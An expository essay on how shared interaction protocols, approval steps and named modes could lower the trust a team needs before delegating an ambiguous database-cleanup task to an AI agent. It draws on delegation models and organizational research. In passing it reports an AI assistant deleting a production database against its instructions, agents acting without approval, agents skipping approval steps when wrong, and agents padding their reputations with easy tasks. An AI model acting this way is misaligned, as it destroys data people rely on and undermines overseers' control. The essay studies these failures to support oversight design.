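# Shared interaction protocols as a way to make AI agents predictable to human teams

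## What is an interaction protocol between people and an AI agent?

An interaction protocol is a set of steps and message types that people and an AI agent agree on before they start to work together. It specifies how the agent proposes an action, when it must ask, who approves, what it reports and how it hands over unfinished work. Pilots, soldiers and surgical teams have long used such protocols among themselves. Companies now give AI agents access to files, email and databases, which raises the question of whether a protocol would let a team hand over an unclear task with less trust in the agent.

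A team member might ask an AI agent to remove duplicate customer records before the team moves its database to a new system in two days. "Duplicate" could mean two records with the same email address, two with the same name and postal address, or two accounts that one person opened by mistake. But a married couple may share an email address, and a plumber may have separate accounts for home and business. The agent would delete different records depending on which meaning it used, and nobody could restore them.

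### Agents, delegation and trust

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through its own sequence of actions, such as editing files or sending messages. The agent in the example opens the database and deletes rows, whereas a chatbot could explain how to find duplicates. Delegation means giving the agent the task and the authority to act on it, while the team remains answerable for the result. Writers differ on whether accountability stays with the team. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) counts the transfer of responsibility and accountability as part of delegating, along with clear roles and boundaries. In the example, though, a customer whose order history has vanished will complain to the company.

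An agent given a task also gets a good deal of discretion. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) call this unavoidable in *Babysitting AI Agents*, because people delegate in short, under-specified instructions and leave the agent to interpret them, choose its actions and decide what to report. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, and their classifier identified 4,367 that described an agent handling its task in a way the user had not expected, for instance by taking consequential actions without approval. Because people choose what to post, that count is not an estimate of how often agents fail. In a second study, with 73 experienced users, participants thought the failures they rated most severe were also the hardest to notice. For example, a few wrong deletions in a table of forty thousand customers would be both serious and hard to notice.

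The example is ambiguous in two senses. First, the instruction has several reasonable readings, and asking the right person one question can settle which applies. Second, the agent's error rate is unknown. Nobody on the team can tell whether it wrongly matches one pair in a thousand or one in twenty, because nobody has seen it work on this database. Asking a colleague would not resolve this, but running the agent on two hundred pairs and checking the results by hand would at least give a rough estimate.

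Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) give the standard definition of trust in organizational research in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. They define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control that party. The definition is meant for parties that seem to act with a will of their own, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Lee and See extend the idea to machines in *Trust in automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is what the person then does. For example, an operator may trust a system and still leave it off because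 switching it on takes too long.

Mayer and colleagues propose that a person takes a risk on someone once their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. The team could therefore come to delegate either because it trusts the agent more or because it faces less risk. A rule that forbids deletion without approval reduces the risk, but it may not increase trust. It could even hinder trust, since Mayer and colleagues warn that people may attribute good behavior to strong controls when these are in place. Lee and See similarly argue that trust matters less in stable organizations that run on procedure, and that people who trust each other can replace fixed protocols with expectations about what the others are able to do.

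The protocol hypothesis is therefore about *required* trust, which is the lowest probability of a good result at which delegating is better than not delegating. Treating trust as a probability rather than a willingness is a simplification, but it allows a numerical argument.

### Predictable and wrong, reliable and hard to predict

Predictability is how well a teammate can foresee what the agent will do next. Predictable actions are not necessarily good. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Subordinates can foresee the punishment, so they withhold the news.

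Suppose an agent always keeps the older of two matching records and deletes the newer one. The newer records hold the current addresses, so the result is wrong every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a score for outcome consistency in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run each task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, compute (2*p* − 1)² and average the result over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds (*p* = 1) or always fails (*p* = 0) scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The agent that deletes the newer records therefore scores 1. A team that knows the agent does this could plan around it, but would probably not let it work on the live table.

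Suppose a different agent removes exactly the right records in every run. In one run it writes a database script, in another it goes through the table row by row, and in a third it exports everything to a spreadsheet and loads it back. Rabanser and colleagues score this separately, as trajectory consistency, by comparing the types and order of actions in each run. The agent would score well on outcomes and badly on trajectories. It is reliable in the ordinary sense, but a colleague who needs the table on Thursday afternoon cannot tell whether it will be locked, and an auditor has to follow a new trail each time.

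Terms vary between sources. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" for whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the word in the same way. Consistency alone does not let a teammate foresee what an agent will do, because the teammate also has to know the pattern. Someone who first meets the agent on Wednesday does not know that it keeps the older record, even if it always does. People usually learn such patterns through experience. With a protocol, they know the pattern from the first day, provided that the agent follows it.

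### Message formats, procedures and named modes

The word "protocol" has at least three meanings. Software engineers often use it to mean a message format in which each message carries a label for what it does, such as "request", "propose" or "refuse". In the example, the agent finds 412 suspected pairs and sends the list under the label "propose", so the reader knows that it hasn't deleted any records. In free text, "I've dealt with the 412 duplicates" could mean that the agent has listed them or deleted them. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) questions whether natural language, given its ambiguity, is the right medium for teams of people and AI systems. It points to the brevity codes used in aviation and the military, and notes that researchers have done little work on a language for these teams.

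A label does not specify who may approve the proposal or what happens afterwards. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of shared protocols that connect agents and tools. The connection alone does not establish who is responsible for a subtask, or how the plan should change when someone cannot do their part.

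A procedure fills part of that gap by ordering the steps. The agent first asks which reading of "duplicate" applies, then lists the matching pairs without changing them. The database owner strikes out the doubtful ones and approves the rest. The agent deletes the approved duplicates and reports how many records it removed and which it left alone. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) observe in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* that people with a shared script can draw conclusions from what a partner does not do. If no list has arrived by Thursday noon, the team can infer that the agent has deleted nothing and that there is still time to do the job by hand. They add that some work is scripted much more tightly than other work, as with evidence handling in a crime lab compared with a design team's work, and that even a thorough plan will need adjusting.

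A named mode is a labeled state in which the agent has a fixed set of permissions. In "plan only" mode, the agent may read the customer table and propose deletions but may not change anything. In a mode such as "delete with approval", it may remove a pair once the owner has confirmed it. Several current products offer such modes. A mode does not have to specify an order of steps. Modes are convenient because people can see from one short label what the agent may do, provided they have read the permissions it stands for.

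The protocol needs a rule for who may switch the agent from one mode to another (a mode switch) and how the rest of the team finds out. If a colleague moves the agent out of "plan only" and tells nobody, the others may mistake its next list of pairs for a proposal when the records are already gone.

### Why partners need to foresee and direct each other

Klein and colleagues start from Herbert Clark's linguistic work on how much coordination an ordinary conversation takes. They define a joint activity as one in which the parties intend to work together and each party's actions depend on the other's. Two musicians who play the same piece in separate rooms are not playing a duet. It is debatable whether an AI agent can intend anything, but the people and the agent in the customer-records case clearly depend on each other. The people running the migration cannot freeze the table until the agent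 has finished, and the agent cannot finish until the owner has answered its question.

One of their examples is a convoy of two cars. Alice knows the way home from a party, and Bob, who lives in the same direction, does not. If they have arranged the convoy only through a third person, Bob may think Alice is lost when she takes side streets and turn off, leaving her to circle back and look for him. If they had agreed on it directly, each would be obliged to signal the other before dropping out. Alice would also drive more slowly and pass up a shorter but more complicated route to make herself easier to follow.

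Klein and colleagues derive three requirements from cases like this. Partners must be able to predict one another. They need common ground, which is enough shared knowledge and assumptions to make sense of short messages. They must also be able to redirect each other when conditions change. People who have worked together for years can do much of this through habit and precedent. A new agent has no history with the team, so they have to rely more on explicit agreement.

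Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned these ideas into requirements for people who build robots, drawing on a list of ten challenges for automation that Klein and co-authors had also published in 2004. They name three properties:

- Observability: partners can see the relevant parts of the agent's status, and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings.
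- Predictability: partners can rely on the agent's actions when they plan their own. Johnson and colleagues note that prior agreements are one way to get there.
- Directability: partners can change what the agent does, by a command or by something milder, such as a suggestion or a warning.

In the example, a running count of the pairs examined would make the agent observable. The rule that deletion follows approval makes its next step predictable, and a stop command that works halfway through the table makes it directable. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues give a similar list for agents built on language models in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*. Before the run, the user needs to know what the agent can do; during it, what the agent is doing and about to do; and afterwards, whether it reached the goal and what else it changed. They stress that people should be able to correct misunderstandings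 before the agent does something irreversible. When a deletion is permanent, communication afterwards has little value.

Johnson and colleagues advise designers to aim for enough of each property rather than as much as possible, since too much information can do as much harm as too little. If the agent asked for a separate confirmation of each of the 412 pairs, the owner would probably be clicking "yes" without reading long before the end. Mirsky and colleagues note that repeated requests for approval burden users, and that passing a decision to a person achieves little if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. All of this rests on argument and design experience, much of it with human teams and robots. It gives good reason to expect that a protocol would help, but it doesn't measure how much.

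### The hypothesis as a chain of links

The full hypothesis is that a shared interaction protocol lowers the trust a team needs before it delegates an unclear task, and that this benefit outweighs what the team gives up. The hypothesis is too broad to test as stated, but researchers can split it into five narrower claims and check each separately. All five must be true for the hypothesis to hold.

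1. The protocol is clear. Two people who read it independently should give the same answer when someone asks whether the agent may delete a pair with matching emails and different surnames. Mirsky and colleagues observe that the authority people give an agent is often far less explicit than the outcome they ask for, so clarity is not something to assume.

2. The agent complies, above all in the cases where it is about to err. An agent that seeks approval for 400 easy pairs and skips it for the 12 doubtful ones complies 97 percent of the time and protects hardly anyone. Rabanser and colleagues recall that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it.

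3. People understand the mode. They know which state the agent is in and what that state permits. A researcher can test this by stopping the work midway, asking people what the agent will do next, and then letting it run.

4. People delegate better, which may mean delegating less. Lee and See describe failures in both directions. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, while some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. A useful protocol would lead the team to hand over the exact email matches, say, and keep the family accounts for itself.

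5. The gain exceeds the lost flexibility. A rule that only identical email addresses count as duplicates is easy to state and easy to follow, and it could leave most of the real duplicates in the table. A rule that only the database's owner may approve deletions stops the work altogether if the owner is away until Monday. A fair test would compare teams with and without the protocol on the same tasks, including some that its designers did not foresee.

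## How could a protocol lower the trust that delegation needs?

A protocol can make delegation worthwhile at a lower probability of success by making the agent's mistakes less damaging. A simple model of the customer-records example shows how. All its hours and percentages are illustrative.

### The threshold without a protocol

Suppose the team can either remove the duplicates by hand or give the job to the agent. Let *p* be the probability that the agent gets the job right. Let *B* be what the team gains if it does and *L* what the team loses if it doesn't, both compared with doing the work by hand. The expected value of delegating is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is above zero when

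*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the required trust. If a correct run saves 10 staff hours and a wrong one adds 90, mostly for apologizing to customers and reconstructing their order histories from old invoices, the required trust is 90/(10 + 90) = 0.90. A team that thinks the agent has an 85 percent chance of a correct run should do the work by hand, even though the agent would probably succeed.

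The threshold rises with the possible loss from a mistake. For a gain of 10 hours, a possible loss of 10 hours gives a threshold of 0.50, and a possible loss of 990 hours gives 0.99. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a similar rule for the "delegation envelope", the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action belongs in the envelope if its probability of satisfying all the applicable requirements is high enough. The minimum probability may rise, but never fall, as the action becomes more severe. The formula above is one way to set that minimum.

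The model is crude. It counts a run as either right or wrong, although three bad deletions are much less serious than a hundred. It also treats an expected hour lost as equal to an expected hour gained, but a team that especially fears a disaster would want a higher probability than the formula gives.

### What an approval step changes

Suppose the team now adds a protocol that requires the agent to send the database owner a list of the records it would delete and wait for approval. This step takes 1 hour, and the owner catches 80 percent of wrong runs. When the owner catches one, the team spends 2 hours on rework and is then back where it would have been without the agent.

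A correct run now gains 10 − 1 = 9 hours. A wrong run loses 1 hour to the step, plus 2 hours of rework in 80 percent of cases and 90 hours of damage in the other 20 percent, for an average of 1 + 1.6 + 18 = 20.6 hours. The required trust falls to 20.6/29.6, or about 0.70. The team that thinks the agent has an 85 percent chance of being right would now gain about 4.6 hours on average by delegating, compared with losing 5 without the protocol. The agent is as likely to be wrong as before, but most of its mistakes now lose the team 3 hours instead of 90.

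This result doesn't depend much on how long the review takes. If the owner still caught 80 percent of the wrong runs, the review could take about 7 hours before the required trust rose back to 0.90. The catch rate matters more. If the owner caught fewer than about 11 percent of the wrong runs, the protocol would raise the required trust, because the team would be spending time on a review that rarely found anything.

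Very reliable agents don't need the step. It saves 69.4 hours on average when the agent is wrong and wastes 1 hour when the agent is right, so it wastes more time than it saves when *p* is above about 0.986. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, makes the same point more generally. Negotiating, writing a contract and verifying the result all add overhead, so the paper describes a "complexity floor" below which short, low-stakes and predictable tasks should skip all three.

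The owner could also review only some of the deletions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a conceptual model in which *a* is the share of actions that an agent takes without review, *c* the cost of reviewing one action and *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed one. The cost per action is

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + β*a*),

where β stands for how strongly unreviewed errors feed into later ones. If errors do not spread (β = 0), the cheapest policy is to review everything when *h* exceeds *c* and nothing otherwise. If they do spread, a mixture can be best. With the parameters the authors chose, an agent whose errors cost a third as much as a review should act alone in 78 percent of cases, and one whose errors cost 80 percent as much should act alone in only 8 percent. In the records example, this would favor approving identical email addresses in bulk and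 reading the family accounts one by one.

Besides lowering the threshold, a protocol can raise *p* when an instruction is ambiguous. Suppose the agent picks the intended meaning of "duplicate" 80 percent of the time, and then does the job correctly in 95 percent of those cases. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, which is too low without an approval step and just high enough with one. If the protocol also requires the agent to ask which meaning applies, and the answer settles it, *p* rises to 0.95, which is above even the original threshold of 0.90. For an unclear task, a two-minute question may therefore help more than an hour of review, though the two work best together.

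### When the agent skips the step

These figures assume that the agent always sends the list and waits. If it instead skips this step at random in 10 percent of runs and deletes the records straight away, the required trust rises from 0.70 to about 0.75, still well below 0.90.

Now suppose the agent never skips the step when it is right but skips it in half of the runs when it is wrong. This could easily happen, because one misunderstanding can cause both errors. An agent that mistakes the plumber's two accounts for an obvious duplicate may also conclude that there is nothing to ask about. The average wrong run then loses the team an amount of time halfway between 20.6 and 90 hours, and the required trust is about 0.86.

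| Arrangement | Gain if right (hours) | Loss if wrong (hours) | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protocol | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Protocol, always followed | 9 | 20.6 | 0.70 |
| Skipped at random in 10% of runs | 9.1 | 27.5 | 0.75 |
| Skipped in half of wrong runs only | 9 | 55.3 | 0.86 |
| Skipped in every wrong run | 9 | 90 | 0.91 |

An average compliance rate would even make the less trustworthy agent look better. If that agent is wrong in 10 percent of its runs and skips the step in half of those, it skips the step in only 5 percent of all runs, while the forgetful agent skips it in 10 percent.

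The reviewer's attention matters just as much. If a busy owner catches 40 percent of wrong runs instead of 80, the required trust is again about 0.86, even if the agent follows the protocol perfectly. If the owner approves without reading, it returns to 0.91.

The protocol thus shifts some of the team's trust from the agent's judgment about duplicates to its habit of stopping to ask and the owner's care in reading the list. In *Issues of trust and control on agent autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2002) similarly argue, from a theoretical analysis, that control can create enough confidence to delegate when trust in the agent alone would not suffice, but that it also requires trust in the control itself, in whoever exercises it, and in the agent as the party being monitored. If the team set the database permissions to block the agent from deleting anything until the owner approves, it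 would rely on whoever set the permissions instead of on the agent's compliance.

This exchange is often a good one because it is usually easier to find out whether an agent stops before deleting than whether it can recognize a married couple who share an email address. A team can also use the same stopping rule for many tasks.

### When nobody knows the odds

The team in the example doesn't know *p* and might think only that it lies between 0.75 and 0.97. One rule for such cases is to work out each option's lowest expected value over that range and choose the option whose lowest value is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this worst-case rule its axiomatic foundation in 1989.

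At *p* = 0.75, where both expected values are lowest, delegating is worth 7.5 − 22.5 = −15 hours without the protocol and 6.75 − 5.15 = +1.6 hours with it. Doing the job by hand has a value of zero, so a team that follows the rule would delegate with the protocol and refuse without it. But the margin is so small that the worst case falls to just below zero if the agent forgets the step at random in 10 percent of runs. If it skips the step in half of the wrong runs, the worst case is about −7 hours.

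By lowering the required trust, a protocol also reduces how much evidence a team needs, because the rule is to compare the bottom of the range with that requirement. Suppose the team tests the agent on separate, comparable databases and it makes no mistakes. After 29 clean runs, the team could say with 95 percent confidence that *p* is at least 0.90. It would need only 9 to say with the same confidence that *p* is above the protocol's threshold of about 0.70. A team with two days until the migration may have time for 9 runs but not 29.

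The worst-case rule's weakness is that it ignores everything in the range except the lower limit. A nervous team that sets that limit at 0.50 would refuse to delegate even with the protocol, however likely it thought the higher values were. The rule is easier to defend when the range comes from trial runs than when someone has guessed it.

### Rules that work whatever the agent wants

Frankel's *Aligned Delegation* (2011) applies worst-case reasoning to a different unknown, the agent's aims. In one example, a school needs a teacher to grade a class. Only the teacher knows how well each student did, but the school doesn't know whether she is too strict, too generous, or inclined to give both too many failing grades and too many A's. If she can grade freely, the school benefits from her knowledge but is also harmed by her bias.

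The school could instead fix in advance how many students receive each grade and ask the teacher only to rank them. A strict teacher and a generous one would then submit the same ranking, since neither can change the number of A's and both would rather give them to the better students. Frankel calls a rule "aligned delegation" if it leads every type of agent to act as though it shared the aims of the principal, the party that delegates. He proves that, under certain assumptions, a well-chosen ranking rule gives the principal the best guaranteed result. Roughly, under any looser rule, some extreme agent would push the grades in its preferred direction regardless of how the students did.

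His numerical examples show how much accuracy the restriction loses. He assumes that the quality of each student's work is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the school wants grades to match quality as closely as possible. The best ranking rule for *N* students then achieves (*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1) of the improvement that perfect grading would bring over giving everyone 0.5. That is a third for two students and 82 percent for ten. If the school knows that the teacher's only bias is to raise or lower every grade by the same amount, it can fix just the class average and let her choose the individual grades. This achieves (*N* − 1)/*N* of the improvement, or half for two students. But fixing only the average would work badly with a teacher who liked to give everyone a B.

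In the records example, the agent could rank the 412 suspected pairs from most to least likely to be duplicates, and the team could delete one record from each of the top 300. An agent that tends to delete too much would then produce the same result as one that tends to delete too little.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The agent can see the facts relevant to each decision. The guarantee holds for any number of decisions, although in the grading example the rule achieves more as the class grows.
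- The principal knows its own preferences and how the facts are likely to be distributed, and commits to the rule in advance. It cannot check the facts independently or pay the agent according to its choices.
- The principal and the agent agree on the ordering, so that both want better grades for better students. If the agent must make each decision before it sees the next case, Frankel needs a stronger assumption about their preferences, and a quota replaces the ranking.
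- The agent's possible aims are varied enough to include some extreme ones. If they are not, a looser rule such as the fixed class average may do better.

Two of these are doubtful for AI agents with unclear tasks. A fixed ranking rule corrects for an agent that sees the facts but has different aims, not for one that cannot tell a duplicate from a plumber's second account. The agreement about ordering also fails if the instruction has several readings. An agent that takes "duplicate" to mean a shared email address will put the married couple at the top of the list, while a team that means "the same person" wants them at the bottom. Someone also has to choose the number 300. If only 200 pairs are real duplicates, the rule deletes 100 good records. Frankel's result supports the idea that rules can replace knowledge of an agent's aims, but the team would first have to settle what the instruction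 means.

### Does control drive out trust?

In the model, control does no harm beyond the hours it takes. Research on people suggests that this may be too optimistic. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes an experiment that Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan published in 2002. One participant received $8 and could keep it or pass it to a second person, which turned it into $24. The second person could then split the money evenly, $12 each, or keep $20 and return $4. Some participants first heard that the second person had chosen a binding contract and, after two rounds, that the same person had now rejected it. Others played all four rounds without contracts.

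Everyone passed the money on while contracts were in place, but only about 40 percent did when the contracts disappeared. In the group without contracts, about 86 percent passed it on at first, and that share did not fall in the third round. Malhotra and Murnighan explain the fall by suggesting that people credited the contract for their partner's good behavior, and so learned nothing about whether the partner was trustworthy. But part of the fall may have happened because someone who turns down a contract after two rounds of using one can seem to be planning to cheat, a signal that players without contracts never received.

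A second line of research studies how people respond to being controlled. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) reports an experiment in which a principal could impose a minimum level of performance before the agent, also a person, decided how much to contribute. Most agents contributed less when the principal imposed the minimum, and most of those who did so said they took it as a sign of distrust. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) repeated the treatments with low and medium minimums four times, with 476 participants, and also found hidden costs, but these were usually too small to undo the benefits of control. The hidden costs did outweigh the benefits in a further experiment with 228 people who received a flat fee regardless of what they did. People may therefore object to control more strongly when the decision has no effect on their pay.

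Contracts between companies show a more mixed pattern. *Trust and collaboration in the aftermath of conflict* (Malhotra and Lumineau, 2011) studied 102 business disputes from the files of one Western European law firm. It separated control provisions, which protect against a partner who cheats, from coordination provisions, which align what the two sides expect of each other. Both kinds went with more trust in the partner's competence. But control provisions also went with less trust in the partner's goodwill, and overall they made companies less likely to keep working together. Coordination provisions made continued collaboration more likely. Every company in the sample had been in a dispute, so the pattern may differ in relationships that go well.

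Only one of the two mechanisms behind these findings depends on the agent being human. Kosfeld and Falk's participants worked less because they felt distrusted. There is no good reason to assume that an AI agent would do the same, although restrictive instructions could change its performance for other reasons. If an approval step lowered *p*, the calculation above would overstate the step's benefit. A team could check for this by comparing the agent's lists with and without the step.

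Malhotra and Murnighan's explanation assumes only that people draw conclusions from what they see. If an agent works for six months in a database where it cannot delete anything, its team learns nothing about whether it would wait for approval if it could delete. If the team then lifts the block, it may trust the agent too little, as in the experiment, or too much, because nothing has gone wrong so far.

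Unlike a binding contract, an approval step produces a record of the agent's judgment, because the owner sees every list, including the mistakes, before it takes effect. If the owner reads 50 lists carefully and has to correct 4, the team can estimate that *p* is roughly 0.92, and could use this estimate to decide whether to keep the step. A ban on deletions would make the database just as safe but would produce no such record.

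Malhotra and Lumineau's distinction between control and coordination can also help teams write a protocol. "The agent may not delete without approval" is control, and "the agent sends its list by Wednesday noon and marks the doubtful pairs" is coordination. Much of a good protocol is coordination, which in their data did not come with the loss of goodwill that control did.

### Authority, verification and accountability

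The model has one agent, one owner and one decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* sets out what delegation would need in larger systems, where agents pass work on to other agents. It is a design proposal rather than an experiment, but many of its parts correspond to terms in the model. It first uses "trust" for the delegator's degree of belief that the agent will do the task as intended, which is *p* in the model, and later for the threshold that the delegator sets for a particular context, which is the required trust.

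The paper's proposals on authority mostly reduce *L*. An agent with little track record would work under spending caps and mandatory oversight, and would gain freedom as its reputation improved. For high-stakes tasks, an agent would get access only when it was needed and only until the task ended. If an agent delegated part of the job to another, it could pass on only the permissions that part required. In the example, an agent that could reach only the 412 suspected pairs could not damage the other records in the table. The paper warns that agents could build up a reputation by accepting only easy tasks. A success rate from tidy databases would be a poor estimate of *p* for a messy one.

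On verification, the paper proposes "contract-first decomposition". A delegator should hand over a task only if someone can check the result precisely, and should otherwise split it until each piece can pass or fail a check. The team could separate exact email matches, which a database query can confirm, from accounts that may belong to the same household. If a check caught 99 percent of wrong runs at the same cost as before, the required trust would fall from 0.70 to about 0.30. Some pieces will still be impossible to check precisely. However finely the team divides the household accounts, someone has to decide whether two people with the same surname and address are one customer.

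Accountability is harder to fit into the model because it changes who bears the loss without making the loss smaller. The paper proposes "liability firebreaks" for long chains of delegation, which are points where an agent must either take full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. An AI agent cannot pay compensation, so a company or an insurer would have to. If the vendor agreed to cover half of the 90 hours, the team's own required trust would fall from 0.90 to 45/55, or about 0.82, even without an approval step. But the customers would be no safer, and the team would have less reason to be careful with them.

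The paper also warns against putting a person into the chain merely to take the blame, which it calls a "moral crumple zone". An approval step could easily have this effect. The owner might receive 412 pairs at 5 p.m. the day before the migration, with no order histories to compare. She would have the authority to reject the list but no practical way to judge it, and if she approved it, the log would still show her approval.

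## What do routines do for human teams?

Organizations have long used routines to divide much of their unclear work among colleagues who barely know each other. In hiring, for example, applicants send in their papers, someone screens and interviews them, and the organization makes an offer or sends a rejection. *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (Feldman and Pentland, 2003) defines a routine as "a repetitive, recognizable pattern of interdependent actions, involving multiple actors". An interaction protocol is an attempt to write down such a pattern before anyone has performed it, so studies of routines give some idea of what a protocol can do for a team and how much people have to add themselves.

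### Accountability, predictability and common understanding

In 2009 Gerardo Okhuysen and Beth Bechky reviewed the research on coordination and proposed that routines, plans, schedules and meetings all help people work together by creating the same three conditions. Accountability means people know who is responsible for which part of the work. Predictability means they know which steps are coming and roughly when. Common understanding means they share a view of the task and how their own part fits into it. The review offers this as a framework for earlier findings rather than a tested theory, but each condition can be checked for an AI agent.

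An agent can provide part of accountability by reporting what it has done. *Team Scaffolds* (Valentine and Edmondson, 2015), a study of a hospital emergency department, quotes a resident (a junior doctor) who would ask after an hour and a half whether a nurse had drawn a patient's blood, and would hear that the nurse had been unable to get a line in. An agent with a good log could answer such a question faster than a nurse. But a nurse also has a job and a reputation to protect, which is a reason to draw the blood before anyone asks. The agent has nothing comparable at stake, so a person, such as the database owner, still has to answer for its work.

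Predictability is easier to achieve, since a protocol can provide it from the first day if the agent complies. People can also predict human colleagues from what they know about people in general. Another resident in the same department noticed that nurses slowed down near the end of their shifts, so he reminded them out loud of what he still needed. An agent doesn't get tired, but it might mishandle every surname with an accent mark, which experience with nurses would not help anyone foresee.

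Common understanding is the hardest to check. An agent can define a duplicate as "the same person entered twice" and still put the married couple on its list. A better test is for the owner and the agent to sort the same 20 doubtful pairs separately and compare the results. If they disagree on six, they do not yet mean the same thing by "duplicate". The owner can explain those six cases, but the explanation will help next month only if someone saves it where the agent will read it.

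### How strangers manage to work together

Film crews, cockpit crews and disaster teams often have to start work before their members know each other. In a 1996 essay, Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer called what makes this possible "swift trust". They argued that members of temporary groups deal with each other mainly as holders of roles. A camera operator who meets a new sound engineer assumes that she can do what sound engineers normally do, and revises that assumption only if something goes wrong. The essay is a theoretical argument and includes no measurements of trust in such groups.

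In *Gaffers, Gofers, and Grips*, Bechky (2006) observed film crews, which change with every project, and found that they are less improvised than they look because a stable system of roles carries over from one film to the next. Newcomers got a rough idea of the work from their job title and learned the details on set from colleagues, who thanked them enthusiastically for doing their part, corrected them politely and joked about who does what.

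*Latitude or Latent Control* (Bechky and Chung, 2018) helps show how much people add to the formal structure by comparing four film projects with a manufacturer of chipmaking equipment. The studios gave their crews a lot of freedom, and the crews coordinated mostly by adjusting to each other as they worked. The manufacturer's engineers, technicians and assemblers visibly followed company procedure and sorted out many problems behind the scenes. *Stepping In and Out* (2021) follows two other film crews, who also coordinated through practices that seemed to depart from the formal structure. If an AI agent can follow only the official procedure, its human colleagues will have to do all of this adjusting.

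Valentine and Edmondson measured the effects of a change in structure at an emergency department. The department had clear roles but performed very badly. A nurse took a patient's chart from a counter, did the nursing work and put the chart back. Any available resident then picked it up, followed by any available senior doctor. A doctor might share six patients with six different nurses, and staff often did not know whom to ask about a delay.

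The hospital then divided the department into four "pods". Each had its own space, its own queue of patients, and places for one senior doctor, one or two junior doctors and usually three nurses. Staff joined a pod more or less at random for each shift, and within five hours everyone in it might have changed. Some worked together for an hour before they introduced themselves. But they could now see who their partners were, and they shared responsibility for the same patients. Valentine and Edmondson call this structure a "team scaffold" because it lets a changing set of people act like a team.

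The data cover 503 days and 620 staff. The average time a patient spent in the department fell from 8.3 to 5.3 hours. After allowing for earlier trends and for changes in staffing and training, the estimated improvement was about three hours, or nearly 40 percent. On an average day, each person worked with about 13 colleagues instead of 17, and this reduction statistically accounted for 38 percent of the effect. The death rate and other measures of quality did not change significantly.

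A single hospital with an unusually poor starting point is weak evidence for a general rule. As part of the same redesign, the hospital also standardized nursing assessments, discharge paperwork and laboratory work, and added computer alerts for patients who had waited too long, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. The pods also competed with each other, in what staff jokingly called the "Pod Wars", and nurses became less willing to help outside their own pod. *When Equity Seems Unfair* (Valentine, 2018) studied temporary teams in four emergency departments and found effective coordination in only two. Valentine argues that coordination depends partly on whether staff believe the people in charge are able to act fairly.

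Clear role names were therefore not enough in this hospital. A team that labels its agent "data assistant" is at roughly the same stage as the hospital was with the charts on the counter, and still has to decide which people the agent works with and which records they are jointly responsible for. Some overlap in skills probably also helps. Medical Xpress' *In hospital emergency department, teams with disconnected roles found to be less effective* (2024) reports on research with hundreds of teams, in which those whose members had more distinct capabilities did worse than those with more overlap. If only the agent can write a database query, nobody can take over when it gets stuck, and few people can judge its list.

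Role names also carry less information when they are applied to software. Strangers can work with a nurse because a nursing school and a licensing board have tested anyone who holds that title, but anyone can call an agent a "reviewer" without testing it. A named mode such as "plan only" could work like a professional title, but only if someone has tested whether agents in that mode avoid making changes.

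### Are routines rigid?

Older research treated stability as the defining feature of a routine. Cyert and March argued in 1963 that many of a firm's rules change so slowly that a model of the firm can assume they change only modestly. In 1982, Nelson and Winter used "routine" as a general term for everything regular and predictable in how firms behave. On this view, routines make an organization predictable but also slow to change, and they change mainly after a crisis or some other outside shock.

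Feldman (2000), in *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, set out to explain the stability of routines but found that most of the ones she studied changed substantially. She spent about 1,750 hours over four years with the student housing department of a large state university, and chose five annual routines that she thought were especially unlikely to change. At the start, for example, students who wanted to work in several residence halls had to apply to each one separately, and might receive several offers. Later, they sent in one application, went through one central screening and received at most one offer. The steps of hiring stayed the same, but people carried them out differently. Feldman attributes such changes to the participants, who adjusted a routine when the last round had fallen short of what they wanted or had shown them a new possibility.

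Feldman and Pentland built a theory on these observations. They distinguish the routine as people conceive of it (its "ostensive" aspect) from the routine as particular people perform it on a particular day (its "performative" aspect). The idea guides the performance, but no performance matches it exactly, so routines keep changing as people perform them. Some deviations disappear, while people repeat others until these become part of what they mean by, say, "how we hire".

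A written protocol is an object, separate from both of these two aspects. Matsubayashi (2025), in *Theoretical Developments of the Ostensive Aspect in Routine Dynamics*, recounts an example that Pentland and Feldman used to make this point. A mechanic at a car dealership laughed as he explained that management had put up a poster saying the customer is always right. The routine included the mechanic's own idea of how to treat customers, but not the poster. A team could easily treat a protocol in a shared folder the same way. Matsubayashi also finds that the "ostensive" aspect has never had a consistent meaning, and that researchers increasingly study the patterns that actions themselves form. A team with an AI agent therefore has reason to read the agent's logs as well as its instructions.

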